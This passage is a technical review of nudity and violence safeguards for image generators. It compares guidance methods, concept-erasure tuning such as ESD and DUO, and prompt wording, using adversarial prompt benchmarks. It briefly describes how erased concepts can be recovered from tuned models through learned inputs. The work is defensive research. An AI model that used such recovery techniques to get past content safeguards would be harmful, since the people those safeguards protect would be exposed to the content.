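The strongest results come from small images with fixed classes. Koulischer and colleagues removed one class at a time from CIFAR10, a collection of photos in ten classes. For all four classes tested, their method preserved image quality and the balance of the other classes better than negative prompting or Safe Latent Diffusion when few forbidden images remained. However, when they removed zeros from a generator of handwritten digits, it drew too many ones and sevens, which look least like a zero, and too few twos and fives.

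Their test on Stable Diffusion 2 covered only five prompts, with 32 images for each setting. They used CLIP to measure how similar each picture remained to the original when the negative prompt was related to it ("egg, sausage" for an English breakfast) or unrelated ("the view of a skyline"). With their method, similarity averaged 0.052 higher for unrelated text, so the method changed the picture less when there was nothing to remove. With ordinary negative prompting, the gap was only 0.007. They didn't measure whether the unwanted objects had disappeared.

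Choi and colleagues ran that larger test for nudity and ran into a different problem. On CIFAR10, "not an airplane" means one of nine other classes, but "not nudity" covers almost every possible picture, so the program has no clear alternative to compare against. In their version of the method, q rarely came close to 1 and the correction often stayed too weak. When they raised the base strength tenfold, the share of nude images on P4D rose from 52% to 64%, though it was still below the plain model's 85%. A strong early push may have made nudity look less likely, lowering q and weakening every later push.

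Raising r worked better. At r = 2.0, nudity on P4D fell to 13%, but harmless images became blurred or oversaturated more often. Capping the strength improved the harmless images but increased nudity.

### Acting only above a threshold

Choi and colleagues' own method, Concept Removal Guidance, does nothing until a score for the unwanted concept passes a threshold. The contribution of a single step to that score depends on two distances:

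‖ε(z_t, p) − ε(z_t, ∅)‖² − ‖ε(z_t, p) − ε(z_t, n)‖²

The result is high when the prediction for the user's prompt is far from the prediction for the empty prompt and close to the prediction for the unsafe text. In an invented two-dimensional example, the prediction is (0, 0) for the empty prompt and (1, 0) for "nudity". A prompt for a nude that gives (0.9, 0.3) scores 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, while a prompt for a desk that gives (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.82 − 1.62 = −0.80.

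The full score, C, combines the evidence from earlier steps with an estimate of the finished picture based on the current one. If C is at or below the threshold τ, the sampler uses the prediction for the user's prompt unchanged. Otherwise it applies this correction:

ε̂ = ε(z_t, p) − g · (C − τ) / (k · ‖Δ‖²) · Δ, where Δ = ε(z_t, n) − ε(z_t, ∅)

The constant k sets the weight of the current step. Subtracting the full Δ lowers the score by k · ‖Δ‖², so setting g = 1 makes the smallest change that brings the score back to τ. Choi and colleagues found that g = 1.8 worked better.

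With their values of k = 16 and τ = 30, and a made-up ‖Δ‖² of 2, a score of 25 gets no correction. A score of 46 gives a strength of 1.8 × 16/32 = 0.9, and a score of 62 gives 1.8. Above τ, the strength grows linearly with the score, so a small error in the score causes only a small error in the correction.

The table gives their results on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first three columns of figures show the share of images in which NudeNet found nudity. The last two come from 1,000 harmless captions. FID here measures the distance from the plain model's images, so it shows how much a safeguard changes pictures that needed no change. It isn't comparable with the FID values from Schramowski and colleagues.

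| Safeguard | P4D | UnlearnAtk | MMA-Diffusion | CLIP score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 65.5% | 94.9% | 31.10 | – |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 78.8% | 50.7% | 88.5% | 29.31 | 62.59 |
| Fixed negative prompt | 33.8% | 18.3% | 45.3% | 30.49 | 51.74 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 22.5% | 18.3% | 13.9% | 30.79 | 55.97 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 2.6% | 5.9% | 16.4% | 30.85 | 36.05 |

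Concept Removal Guidance removed the most nudity on two of these sets and changed harmless pictures the least. Dynamic Negative Guidance changed harmless pictures more than a fixed negative prompt did, even though it is meant to leave them unchanged.

The threshold accounts for most of the gain in quality. When Choi and colleagues set τ to 0, FID rose to 52.05, about the same as for the fixed negative prompt. At τ = 45, FID fell to 31.16, but nudity on MMA-Diffusion rose to 21.4%. The tradeoff is better than with a fixed negative prompt, but an operator still has to choose between removing more unsafe content and changing images less.

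On newer models, the safety gain remained but the quality gain mostly disappeared. With SDXL, the nudity rate on P4D was 6.0%, compared with 20.5% for a fixed negative prompt, while the FID values were nearly the same (44.77 and 44.81). Stable Diffusion 3 showed a similar pattern. Violence was harder to remove than nudity. Q16 still flagged 25% to 30% of images from prompts designed to produce violence, compared with more than 96% without a safeguard.

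The choice of words also matters. Choi and colleagues picked their seven terms partly by checking which ones matched images from P4D and MMA-Diffusion, two of the sets they then used to test the method. With eight terms suggested by the language model Grok instead, nudity rose from 2.6% to 5.3% on P4D and from 16.4% to 27.1% on MMA-Diffusion. The higher rates are probably fairer estimates for an operator who writes a list without knowing what users will type. The effect was also specific to what the list named, as a list about violence left nudity on P4D almost unchanged, at 83.4%.

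*Decoupled Safety Control* takes the separation further. Most safeguards use the same unsafe text to define what to avoid, detect it, set the direction of the correction and determine how long the correction lasts. The new method makes these decisions separately at each step. It can apply the full correction, apply it without the part that overlaps with the user's prompt, or add nothing to the original safeguard. When the researchers added it to Safe Latent Diffusion, nudity on MMA-Diffusion fell from 88.1% to 16.9%. FID improved from 36.47 to 32.68 but was still worse than the plain model's 25.04. Images also matched harmless prompts slightly less well.

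Human raters put the remaining nudity at 15.3%, close to NudeNet's figure. For a rival method, they found 44.1%, while NudeNet found only 29.7%. NudeNet's results alone would have put the two methods in the right order but understated the difference between them.

### When the prompt also says "no nudity"

People sometimes write "no nudity" in the main prompt of a system that already uses safety guidance. The phrase may pull the picture towards nudity while the guidance pulls it away. No study appears to have measured this combination, so the following account is inferred from the formulas and from separate experiments on negated prompts and on safety guidance.

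Suppose the text encoder largely ignores "no", and the phrase adds a pull of 0.04 towards nudity in one cell of a picture of an office meeting. The table shows the result of applying the medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion to that cell, without momentum. A positive total means a push towards nudity.

| Main prompt | List's pull | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an office meeting" | 0.05 | on | −0.375 |
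| "an office meeting, no nudity" | 0.05 | on | −0.075 |
| "an office meeting" | 0.02 | on | −0.15 |
| "an office meeting, no nudity" | 0.02 | off | +0.30 |

If the list has a stronger effect than the phrase, guidance still outweighs the phrase, but by a smaller margin. If the phrase has the stronger effect, the difference exceeds the threshold and the correction switches off in that cell. The phrase also acts from the first step, while the correction starts only after the warm-up.

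An ordinary negative prompt has a related weakness: when it and the main prompt pull equally hard, the main prompt's own pull remains. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* calls this guidance collapse. The paper's remedy is to start from the prediction for the empty prompt, which kept the result further from the unwanted concept, especially in the later steps. That experiment used prompts written to produce unsafe content, and a brief "no nudity" in an otherwise harmless prompt would probably pull less strongly.

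With Concept Removal Guidance, the likely problem is different. Adding "no nudity" would raise the score, and a higher score triggers a stronger correction, so the nudity would probably stay out. But without the phrase, the score for the office meeting might have stayed below the threshold, and the sampler would have applied no correction. The phrase could therefore distort a picture that didn't need correcting.

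None of this applies if a prompt rewriter deletes the phrase, or if the generator handles negation well, as GPT-Image-1.5 seems to. A direct test would generate images from the same harmless prompts with and without "no nudity", and with and without safety guidance, and compare how often nudity appears in each of the four conditions.

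## Why negative words can weaken a model already trained to be safe

Switching to a safety-tuned model can make an operator's existing safety guidance less effective, although adding a second safeguard seems reasonable. Guidance subtracts the network's own prediction for a word such as "nudity". This works only if the word makes the network predict nudity, which safety tuning is meant to prevent.

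### Two ways to tune a model

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, needs a word for the unwanted content but no training images. It uses two copies of Stable Diffusion, one frozen and one in training. Given a partly denoised picture, the frozen copy predicts the noise twice, once for the unwanted word c and once for the empty prompt. The other copy then learns to give this prediction for c:

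ε_new(z_t, c) = ε_old(z_t, ∅) − η · [ε_old(z_t, c) − ε_old(z_t, ∅)]

The bracket is the word's effect in the original model, and η sets how strongly training reverses it. ESD therefore builds the effect of a negative prompt into the model's weights. For example, if the original model predicts 0.10 for one cell with the empty prompt and 0.14 with "nudity", the word's effect is +0.04. With η = 1, the new model should predict 0.06 for "nudity", an effect of −0.04.

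There are two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters, and suits an artist's style that people request by name. ESD-u changes all the other layers and suits nudity, which can appear when nobody mentions it. On the I2P prompts, ESD-u with η = 1 cut the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134. Higher values removed more but did more damage elsewhere:

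| η | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Direct Unlearning Optimization (DUO) trains a model on pictures instead of a word. Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) argue in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* that tuning against one word leaves too many synonyms and indirect phrasings that still produce unsafe images. They made pairs of pictures that differ mainly in the unsafe content. For nudity, they generated a nude picture, added noise to it and denoised it with "dressed" as the main prompt and "naked" as the negative prompt. The safe picture kept much of the original composition, so the model could learn which part to avoid. They made 256 pairs, though 64 worked about as well.

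For each picture in a pair, let Δ be the tuned network's squared error in predicting the added noise, minus the original network's. The main part of the training loss is

loss = −log σ(β · [Δ(unsafe) − Δ(safe)])

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. (The paper prints a plus sign in one place where its derivation gives a minus.) The loss falls as the network gets worse at reconstructing the unsafe picture and better at the safe one.

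A lower value of the constant β means stronger tuning, which moves the model further from the original. For example, when the difference in brackets reaches 0.004, the loss at β = 250 is still 0.31, so training continues to change the model. At β = 2,000 the loss is already down to 0.0003, and further training can barely reduce it. A second term in the loss keeps the model's prediction for pure noise close to the original model's, which protects unrelated pictures.

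DUO leaves the cross-attention layers unchanged, so the word "nudity" enters the network as it did before, but the later layers now process it differently.

### What happens when guidance subtracts a word the model has unlearned

Here, the response to a word means the difference between the network's prediction for that word and its prediction for the empty prompt. Safety guidance subtracts a fraction of this response. The table uses invented responses and a guidance strength of 0.5. Positive numbers mean a push towards nudity.

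| How the model treats "nudity" | Response | Push from subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| As the original model does | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| As an empty prompt | 0 | 0 |
| In reverse, as ESD's target implies | −1.0 | −0.5 × −1.0 = +0.5 |

Many tuning methods aim for the case in the second row, where safety guidance has no effect. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual approach as mapping the unwanted concept to a neutral one or to an empty prompt. An ordinary negative prompt would also lose its effect on such a model, because "nudity" in the negative field would work like an empty field.

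In the third row, the same subtraction backfires. This follows from ESD's formula, but no published study appears to have tested it by subtracting the erased word from an ESD model and counting the unsafe images.

An ordinary negative prompt could do more harm than safety guidance here. At a guidance scale of 7.5, with a harmless main prompt that pulls neither way, a reversed response of −1.0 gives −6.5 × −1.0 = +6.5, a push towards the unwanted content. The remedy for guidance collapse in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, which starts from the empty prompt, would increase this to +7.5 because it relies on the negative prompt still pointing towards the unwanted content. Safe Latent Diffusion would probably do less damage at its milder settings, because its cell-by-cell switch would leave the correction off in many of the affected cells.

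The effect is probably smaller in practice, because the derivation assumes that training reaches its target and leaves the prediction for the empty prompt unchanged. ESD-u, the version for nudity, changes layers that act regardless of the prompt, so it can also shift the prediction for the empty prompt. When Gandikota and colleagues used it to erase Van Gogh's style, it also removed some of that style from pictures in the manner of other artists. If tuning moves "nudity" to −1.0 and the empty prompt to −0.6, the response is only −0.4 and the push is +0.2. If both move equally, the response is zero. A reversal is more likely with ESD-x.

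*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect evidence. Lu and colleagues increased the strength of several tuning methods and used CLIP to measure how far the pictures for an erased word moved from the originals. With ESD, the pictures moved at first, then mostly stopped changing as the strength increased further. Lu and colleagues conclude that ESD maps the word to roughly what the model draws with no prompt. That fits a response near zero better than a strong reversal, but it doesn't rule out a reversal. A model steered away from a concept also draws ordinary, unrelated pictures, like the white house that Desai and Vasconcelos got from a prompt about a woman on a red carpet. *All but One* (2023) reports that ESD tends to turn erased concepts into completely unrelated ones, which would fit either explanation.

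Researchers also describe ESD's target in different ways. The DUO paper says that ESD trains the model to predict the same noise with or without the unsafe prompt, which would make the response zero. The formula would do this at η = 0, but Gandikota and colleagues set η to 1 or more, and *FlowErase-RL* (2026) still gives the formula with the reversed term.

The tuned network must also still be able to draw nudity for a push towards it to matter. Lu and colleagues show that tuned models can often still draw what they were tuned to erase. Their tests covered ten kinds of object and three art styles. When the prompt named an erased object, ESD-u drew it in 1% of images. When the original model ran the first 5 of 50 steps and ESD-u ran the rest, the object appeared in 32.5% of images, compared with 78% when the original model ran all the steps. A small push in the early steps could therefore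 have a visible effect.

### SAFREE, which edits the prompt

Safety guidance can also act on the prompt's vectors. Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, start with a list of unsafe words, as Safe Latent Diffusion does, but use the list to find and change the risky words in the user's prompt:

1. The text encoder turns each entry in the list into a vector. Together, these vectors define a set of unsafe directions.
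2. The program leaves out one word of the prompt at a time and measures how far the average of the remaining words lies from the unsafe directions.
3. If leaving out a word increases that distance to more than 1% above the average for the other words, the program treats the word as a trigger.
4. It removes the unsafe part of the trigger's vector and keeps the rest.

For example, if the only unsafe direction were (0, 1), a trigger word with the vector (0.3, 0.9) would become (0.3, 0). The sampler uses the edited prompt for five to nine steps, with more steps for larger edits. SAFREE also weakens related features inside the image network. Yoon and colleagues report that it reduced unsafe content by 22% across five test sets compared with other methods that need no training.

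ESD and DUO don't change the text encoder, so SAFREE makes the same edit to a prompt whether or not the image network has had safety tuning. A zero response to "nudity" therefore can't cancel SAFREE as it does safety guidance. SAFREE might still interfere with tuning if the model has learned to avoid nudity when it receives the vector for "naked", because removing the unsafe part of that vector could also remove the cue. This is also an inference from how the methods work, and it fits ESD better than DUO.

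### The test on DUO

Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) tested these combinations in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DUO at four strengths, then added either Safe Latent Diffusion at its medium setting or SAFREE. For nudity they used 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts, a list of 17 unsafe terms and the NudeNet detector. For violence they used 150 I2P prompts, a list of four terms ("bleeding", "suffering", "with a gun" and "horror") and the Q16 classifier.

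The table shows the defense success rate, so higher is safer. The strongest tuning is at the top of each group.

| Test and DUO setting | DUO alone | With Safe Latent Diffusion | With SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, β = 250 | 89.7% | 94.7% | 93.7% |
| Nudity, β = 500 | 92.6% | 93.7% | 84.2% |
| Nudity, β = 1,000 | 71.6% | 71.6% | 68.4% |
| Nudity, β = 2,000 | 44.2% | 48.4% | 56.8% |
| Violence, β = 250 | 60.7% | 56.0% | 54.0% |
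| Violence, β = 500 | 75.3% | 77.3% | 78.7% |
| Violence, β = 1,000 | 61.3% | 76.0% | 79.3% |
| Violence, β = 2,000 | 18.7% | 58.0% | 57.3% |

Of the 16 combinations, 11 were safer than DUO alone, one was equally safe and four were less safe. The largest drop on nudity came from adding SAFREE to the model with β = 500, which lowered the rate from 92.6% to 84.2%, a difference of eight prompts out of 95. On violence, the rate fell only at β = 250, by seven prompts out of 150 with Safe Latent Diffusion and ten with SAFREE.

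The four falls are weak evidence of a backfire. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap like the one on nudity about one time in ten, and a gap like the larger one on violence about one time in four. With 16 comparisons, one or two gaps of that size would be unsurprising even if guidance had no effect. Comparing the results prompt by prompt would be more sensitive, but the paper gives only totals.

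### Does the table support the title?

The title's word "ineffective" is too strong for the violence results. At β = 2,000, either method roughly tripled the defense success rate, and at β = 1,000 the gains were 15 and 18 percentage points. All four gains are too large to be due to chance. The title fits the nudity results much better, since none of the eight changes is clearly larger than chance would produce.

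Shin and colleagues describe the results as marginal improvements on violence and worse performance on nudity, although the table shows that nudity defense improved in five cases out of eight. They are judging how much safety a method provides for a given change to the pictures. They measure that change with a similarity score that compares each picture with the one the original model would have produced. A score of 1 means the two look identical.

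By that standard, adding guidance can be a worse choice than tuning the model harder. With Safe Latent Diffusion added, the DUO model with β = 2,000 blocked nudity for 48.4% of prompts at a similarity of 0.78. DUO alone, with stronger tuning (β = 1,000), blocked it for 71.6% at almost the same similarity, 0.77. People who download a finished model can't choose how strongly it was tuned, though, so the comparison in the table is the relevant one for them.

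The violence results are the best evidence that tuning weakens the effect of negative words. Safe Latent Diffusion helped less as the tuning got stronger (lower β). It added 39 points at β = 2,000, 15 at 1,000 and 2 at 500, but subtracted 5 at 250. SAFREE shows the same pattern. Strongly tuned models having less room to improve doesn't fully explain this, because the models with β = 250 and β = 1,000 both started at about 61%, yet guidance helped only the one with β = 1,000.

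Even so, image distortion may have affected the results at β = 250. The pictures had a similarity of only 0.32 to the originals, and the defense success rate was lower than at β = 500 despite the stronger tuning. The DUO paper also found that tuning against violence was less stable than tuning against nudity, and that image quality had already declined noticeably at β = 500. If the pictures at β = 250 were badly distorted, Q16 may have flagged some that looked disturbing but contained no violence for guidance to remove.

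Shin and colleagues say that a tuned model "no longer responds to explicit negative prompts". This explanation fits DUO less well than ESD, because DUO never trains the layers that read the prompt. The violence results also count against it. Park and colleagues generated their unsafe training pictures from almost the same four phrases that Shin and colleagues put in their list. If the explanation were right, a tuned model should respond least to those words, but they still worked well at the two weakest settings. A more modest version still fits the results. DUO makes unsafe pictures less likely under any prompt, so the words still point towards violence, but with less force as tuning gets stronger.

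The nudity results don't include a test of the same guidance settings on the untuned model, so they don't show how much of the weakness comes from tuning. Other studies give conflicting answers. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), from the same research group, ran both methods on plain Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, apparently with the same 95 prompts. Safe Latent Diffusion raised the defense success rate from 8% to 76%, and SAFREE raised it to 36%. The results on tuned models look very poor next to those gains. But Choi and colleagues found that the medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion didn't help on Ring-A-Bell even without tuning.

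Ring-A-Bell is also a difficult test for guidance in general. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* found that the network's predictions for the user's prompt and for the negative prompt were closer together with Ring-A-Bell prompts than with harmless ones throughout sampling. This brings the Ring-A-Bell prompts closer to guidance collapse, so part of the failure on nudity may come from the test prompts.

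### A learned vector in place of the words

If the negative words no longer lead the model to the unwanted content, guidance needs another input that does. Shin and colleagues left both guidance methods unchanged but replaced the list of words with a single vector. To find it, they showed the tuned model examples of the unwanted content and searched for the input that best accounted for them. Other researchers had developed this kind of search to get forbidden content out of tuned models, and Shin and colleagues used it to find what the safeguard should subtract.

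The table gives the results for nudity. Each cell shows the defense success rate, then the similarity to the original model's pictures.

| DUO setting | Safe Latent Diffusion, words | Safe Latent Diffusion, learned vector | SAFREE, words | SAFREE, learned vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 250 | 94.7%, 0.54 | 100%, 0.42 | 93.7%, 0.55 | 98.9%, 0.49 |
| β = 500 | 93.7%, 0.68 | 97.9%, 0.56 | 84.2%, 0.65 | 96.8%, 0.56 |
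| β = 1,000 | 71.6%, 0.74 | 98.9%, 0.63 | 68.4%, 0.67 | 95.8%, 0.59 |
| β = 2,000 | 48.4%, 0.78 | 93.7%, 0.71 | 56.8%, 0.68 | 94.7%, 0.63 |

The learned vector outperformed the words in all eight nudity cases and all eight violence cases. It raised the nudity rates to between 94% and 100%, while the violence rates ranged from 62% to 95%. The largest gains, about 45 points, are far too large to be due to chance.

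The pictures also changed more, with similarity falling by 0.05 to 0.12 on nudity and by 0.03 to 0.22 on violence. Some of that change may be desirable, since removing nudity has to alter the picture. The paper doesn't report image quality for harmless prompts, so it's unclear what ordinary users would lose.

Part of the gain could also have come from stronger tuning alone. Safe Latent Diffusion with the learned vector reached 93.7% at a similarity of 0.71 with β = 2,000, close to the 92.6% at 0.70 that DUO alone reached with β = 500. But no version of DUO alone got above 92.6% on nudity, while Safe Latent Diffusion with the vector reached 98.9% at β = 1,000 and still kept the pictures closer to the originals than DUO alone did at β = 250.

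A vector learned from the model with β = 500 also worked on the other three, with nudity rates of 91% to 100% under Safe Latent Diffusion and 97% to 99% under SAFREE. The original, untuned model also produced a harmful picture from it. So the tuned models still share an internal representation of nudity with the original, even though the usual words no longer trigger it reliably. Lu and colleagues found the same for erased objects. A learned input brought the object back in 32% of ESD-u's images and 66% of ESD-x's, compared with 1% and 4% when the prompt used the object's name.

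This supports the idea that the words had become less effective, but the vector may have succeeded for another reason. A list of 17 terms that includes "libido", "seductive" and "sexual orientation" is a vague description of what to avoid. Kil and colleagues criticize Safe Latent Diffusion for compressing many different harms into one signal. A vector learned from examples may represent the unwanted content better. If so, it would also work better than the words on an untuned model, which Shin and colleagues didn't test.

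The method needs a collection of harmful images. The researchers also normally learn a separate vector for each tuned model, although sharing one between models worked in their test.

### Other combinations

The DUO paper treats filtering the training data, tuning, guidance and checking the finished image as independent safeguards that an operator can combine. The results above only partly support this for guidance added to DUO. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment by Shin and colleagues, which covers one tuning method on one old model. The experiment didn't test ESD, so the four decreases in its table shouldn't count as evidence for the reversal derived from ESD's formula.

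Na and colleagues also added several guidance methods to DUO, but only for violence, and their own method did best. At each step, it estimates the finished picture, scores that estimate for safety and adjusts the prompt's vectors to improve the score. For nudity, the score comes from NudeNet, so the method doesn't depend on the tuned network's response to "nudity". For violence, the score comes from CLIP, which compares the estimated picture with a written description of violence. That description still defines what to avoid, but CLIP processes it, and DUO's tuning doesn't change the copy of CLIP used for scoring.

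## What happens when a prompt says it is safe

People who can't change a generator's weights or guidance can still add phrases such as "fully clothed" or "safe for work" to a prompt. There is a claim that these phrases can make explicit images more common, especially on safety-tuned models, even though they don't mention nudity and so seem to avoid the trouble that text encoders have with "no nudity".

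No published study appears to have compared a safety-tuned model's images for the same prompts with and without safe framing, so the claim is an untested hypothesis. The nearest evidence comes from models without safety tuning. In one case, extra words seem to have increased nudity, but they came from a dictionary and were not meant to make the picture safe.

Results may differ between "fully clothed" and "safe for work" because only the first describes something visible. Antonyms such as "dirty" also describe something visible, and Gautam and colleagues found that generators follow them somewhat better than phrases such as "no streetlights". "Safe for work" fits an office, a bowl of fruit and a landscape equally well, so its effect depends on which pictures had similar words in their captions during training.

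### Clothing words in models without safety tuning

*Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared three versions of Stable Diffusion on 1,334 prompts likely to produce unsafe images, using ten images per prompt from each version. On average, Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged 20.9% of the images from version 1.5, 14.4% from version 2.1 and 11.3% from SDXL.

Some of the prompts came from users who had tried to prevent nudity. One prompt named an artist famous for erotic comics but asked for the character "with clothes". Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew her naked. Version 2.1 drew her in clothes that left her partly exposed, and SDXL drew safe pictures that fitted the prompt.

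Adding "with clothes" didn't prevent nudity in the two older versions, but this doesn't show that the words backfired. The researchers didn't run the prompt without them, and the artist's name would probably have produced nudity anyway. In version 2.1 the words may have helped a little, since some clothes appeared. Wu and colleagues suspect that the older versions linked certain artists so closely with nudity that the clothing words couldn't separate the two. If they're right, this is under-suppression, as in the bakery example, where bread still appeared.

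SDXL's success partly reflects how the researchers chose their examples. They picked from prompts for which the checker flagged at least half of version 1.5's images but fewer than half of SDXL's, which excluded prompts where SDXL did badly. None of the three models is known to be safety-tuned. Version 2.1 was trained on data with some adult images filtered out, and SDXL's developers haven't disclosed what they did about safety.

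Schramowski and colleagues' work on Safe Latent Diffusion, presented at CVPR in 2023, also involved a clothing word. According to the conference's magazine, CVPR Daily, adding "dressed" to the prompt gave "suboptimal results" and changed the picture too much. They wanted to remove the inappropriate part and keep everything else, so a word that removed all the nudity but also changed the pose would count as a poor result. The article gives no nudity rate with or without the word, so it doesn't show whether "dressed" helped, did nothing or backfired.

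The only comparison that suggests a backfire comes from a project that had little to do with safety. *Fake it till you make it* (Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues, 2022) used Stable Diffusion to make an artificial copy of ImageNet, a large collection of photos for training image classifiers. The simplest prompt was the name of a category, and a few of the images for "sarong" showed partial nudity.

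Some category names are ambiguous, so the researchers also tried adding each category's dictionary definition to the prompt. The one for "sarong" begins "a loose skirt consisting of brightly colored fabric wrapped around the body". The researchers saw more nudity when the prompt included this definition, and they suspect that words like "body" were responsible.

Unlike the other two cases, this comparison includes the prompt without the extra words. But the researchers judged the images by eye and gave no counts. ImageNet has about 1,300 photos per category, so an artificial copy of the same size would have been large enough to measure a rate. The researchers also turned off the safety checker to see what the model produced on its own. If it was off for both prompts, that can't explain the increase.

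"Body" isn't the only possible cause, because the definition also mentions women and the South Pacific. When Schramowski and colleagues tested prompts such as "Japanese body", nudity appeared far more often for some countries, including ones in Oceania, than for African or American ones. Removing one word at a time from the definition would show which of them matters. Definitions also seldom led to nudity. The researchers inspected all 100 categories in a smaller version of the collection and found it in only one other, "ski mask", with certain backgrounds. But most categories are animals or objects, so nudity had little opportunity to appear.

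### What developers expect

Some developers of safeguards add clothing words to prompts on purpose. *CleanVideo* (2026), a method for removing concepts from video generators, includes instructions for rewriting risky prompts as safe ones. For example, "A person stepping out of the shower" becomes "A person wrapped in a towel stepping out of the shower". Under these instructions, the clothing should suit the place, such as a swimsuit at a pool or a robe in a bedroom.

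*Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) also uses prompt rewriting. It instructs the rewriter to remove the unsafe part or replace it with something neutral, and not to add disclaimers or warnings. The rule against disclaimers and warnings would make sense if safety labels backfired, but its purpose may simply be to stop a language model from adding remarks that don't belong in a prompt.

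These instructions show only what the developers expected to work. They suggest that it matters whether the added text describes something to draw, as "wrapped in a towel" does and a disclaimer doesn't. Added text can also reduce unsafe images when a program optimizes it for that purpose, as in *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025).

### Ordinary prompts rarely produce unsafe images

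Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that innocent wording is not generally dangerous, in *No Safe Dose*. They trained the same generator from scratch on seven sets of images, which ranged in size from 100,000 to about 8 million images and in unsafe content from 0% to 9.6%. Each model made 1,000 images from safe prompts and 9,000 from prompts intended to produce unsafe content. The researchers used a classifier called LlavaGuard to assess the results.

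The table covers the four models with the largest training sets.

| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe images from safe prompts | Unsafe images from unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

Across all seven models, LlavaGuard flagged 71 of the 7,000 images from safe prompts, or about 1%. Friedrich and colleagues consider this no more than the classifier's error rate. Training on more unsafe images raised the share of unsafe images from unsafe prompts by more than half but had no visible effect on the share from safe prompts. If innocent wording alone led models to reproduce unsafe material they had learned, that share should have risen too.

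This experiment doesn't test safe framing directly, because its safe and unsafe prompts were different requests. A test of "fully clothed" would need the same request with and without the phrase. The seven models also had no safety tuning. Still, the result suggests that the starting rate for an ordinary prompt is probably close to zero before a safety label is added. The label then has almost nothing to remove, so it can do little except leave the rate unchanged or raise it.

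Other studies seem to contradict the 1% figure. In *Position*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied implicit prompts, which hint at something without naming it. They searched a public gallery for violent, pornographic, disturbing and hateful images, collected the prompts and discarded any that contained a word from a list of unsafe terms. More than 2,000 prompts remained, and some of them produced unsafe images in most of the six generators tested. Very detailed descriptions of body parts were riskier than ordinary words. Schramowski and colleagues used the same gallery and a similar method to build I2P, the prompt set behind the 39% rate for plain Stable Diffusion.

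The difference comes mostly from how the researchers chose the prompts. Yang et al. and Schramowski et al. both started from searches for unsafe pictures, so they collected mildly worded prompts that were often about unsafe subjects. Mild wording therefore doesn't guarantee a safe picture. But the high rates of unsafe pictures from these prompts don't show that mild wording causes them, because neither group compared the prompts with blunter versions of the same requests.

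### Changing the encoder and the training images

Friedrich and colleagues also measured how much the text encoder matters. When they trained the generator only on images that LlavaGuard considered safe, 16.6% of its 10,000 images were still unsafe. They trained it again on the same images with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to unlearn unsafe meanings, as the text encoder, and the rate fell to 9.6%.

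Part of that drop came from replacing the original encoder, T5-Gemma, with CLIP. Ordinary CLIP gave 14.7%, so about 2 of the 7 percentage points came from the switch and the other 5 from SafeCLIP's safety training. A safeguard that works through the prompt's vectors can clearly help, but SafeCLIP changes how the encoder represents unsafe content, while safe framing only adds words for an unchanged encoder to process.

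In the first version of their paper, Friedrich and colleagues concluded that unsafe associations in the text encoder explained the remaining unsafe images. They later tested this by removing a direction in the encoder's vectors that represented unsafe content. The unsafe rate didn't fall (15.6% before, 16.8% after). In the revised paper, they attribute more of the unsafe output to the image network, which can apparently combine harmless things it has learned into unsafe pictures. If so, better wording can remove only part of the problem, even if the encoder represents that wording correctly.

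The researchers found one clear case in which safe material increased unsafe output, but the material was training images, not prompts. They trained each model further on a small collection of attractive photos that four classifiers all considered safe. The rate of unsafe output rose in every model, including the one originally trained without unsafe images, where it went from 16.6% to 25.3%. The researchers suggest that the extra training made the pictures more realistic, and that realistic pictures are flagged more often. Operators therefore can't assume that a measure is safe because its contents look harmless.

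The same paper suggests that newer generators may not all do as well as SDXL did on prompts containing "with clothes". Across 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026, the share of unsafe images rose by about 6 percentage points a year, though most of the growth came from categories other than nudity, which stayed roughly flat. The falling rates Wu and colleagues reported were for three versions of Stable Diffusion from 2022 and 2023.

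### Clothing words can add people

"Fully clothed" implies a person, so adding the phrase to a prompt that doesn't mention one may put a person in the picture. This creates a chance of nudity that a picture without people wouldn't have. The overall rate of nudity is the share of pictures that contain a person multiplied by the share of those pictures in which the person is nude.

The figures in this table are invented.

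| Prompt | Pictures with a person | Nudity among those pictures | Nudity overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a hotel room" | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| "a hotel room, fully clothed" | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
| "a woman in a hotel room" | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| "a woman in a hotel room, fully clothed" | 100% | 2% | 2% |

In both pairs, the phrase makes any given person less likely to be nude. It helps when the prompt already includes a woman, but it backfires in the empty room because it makes people nine times as common. If this explains why safe framing backfires, it should do so mainly in prompts without people, and the effect should disappear when researchers count only pictures that contain someone.

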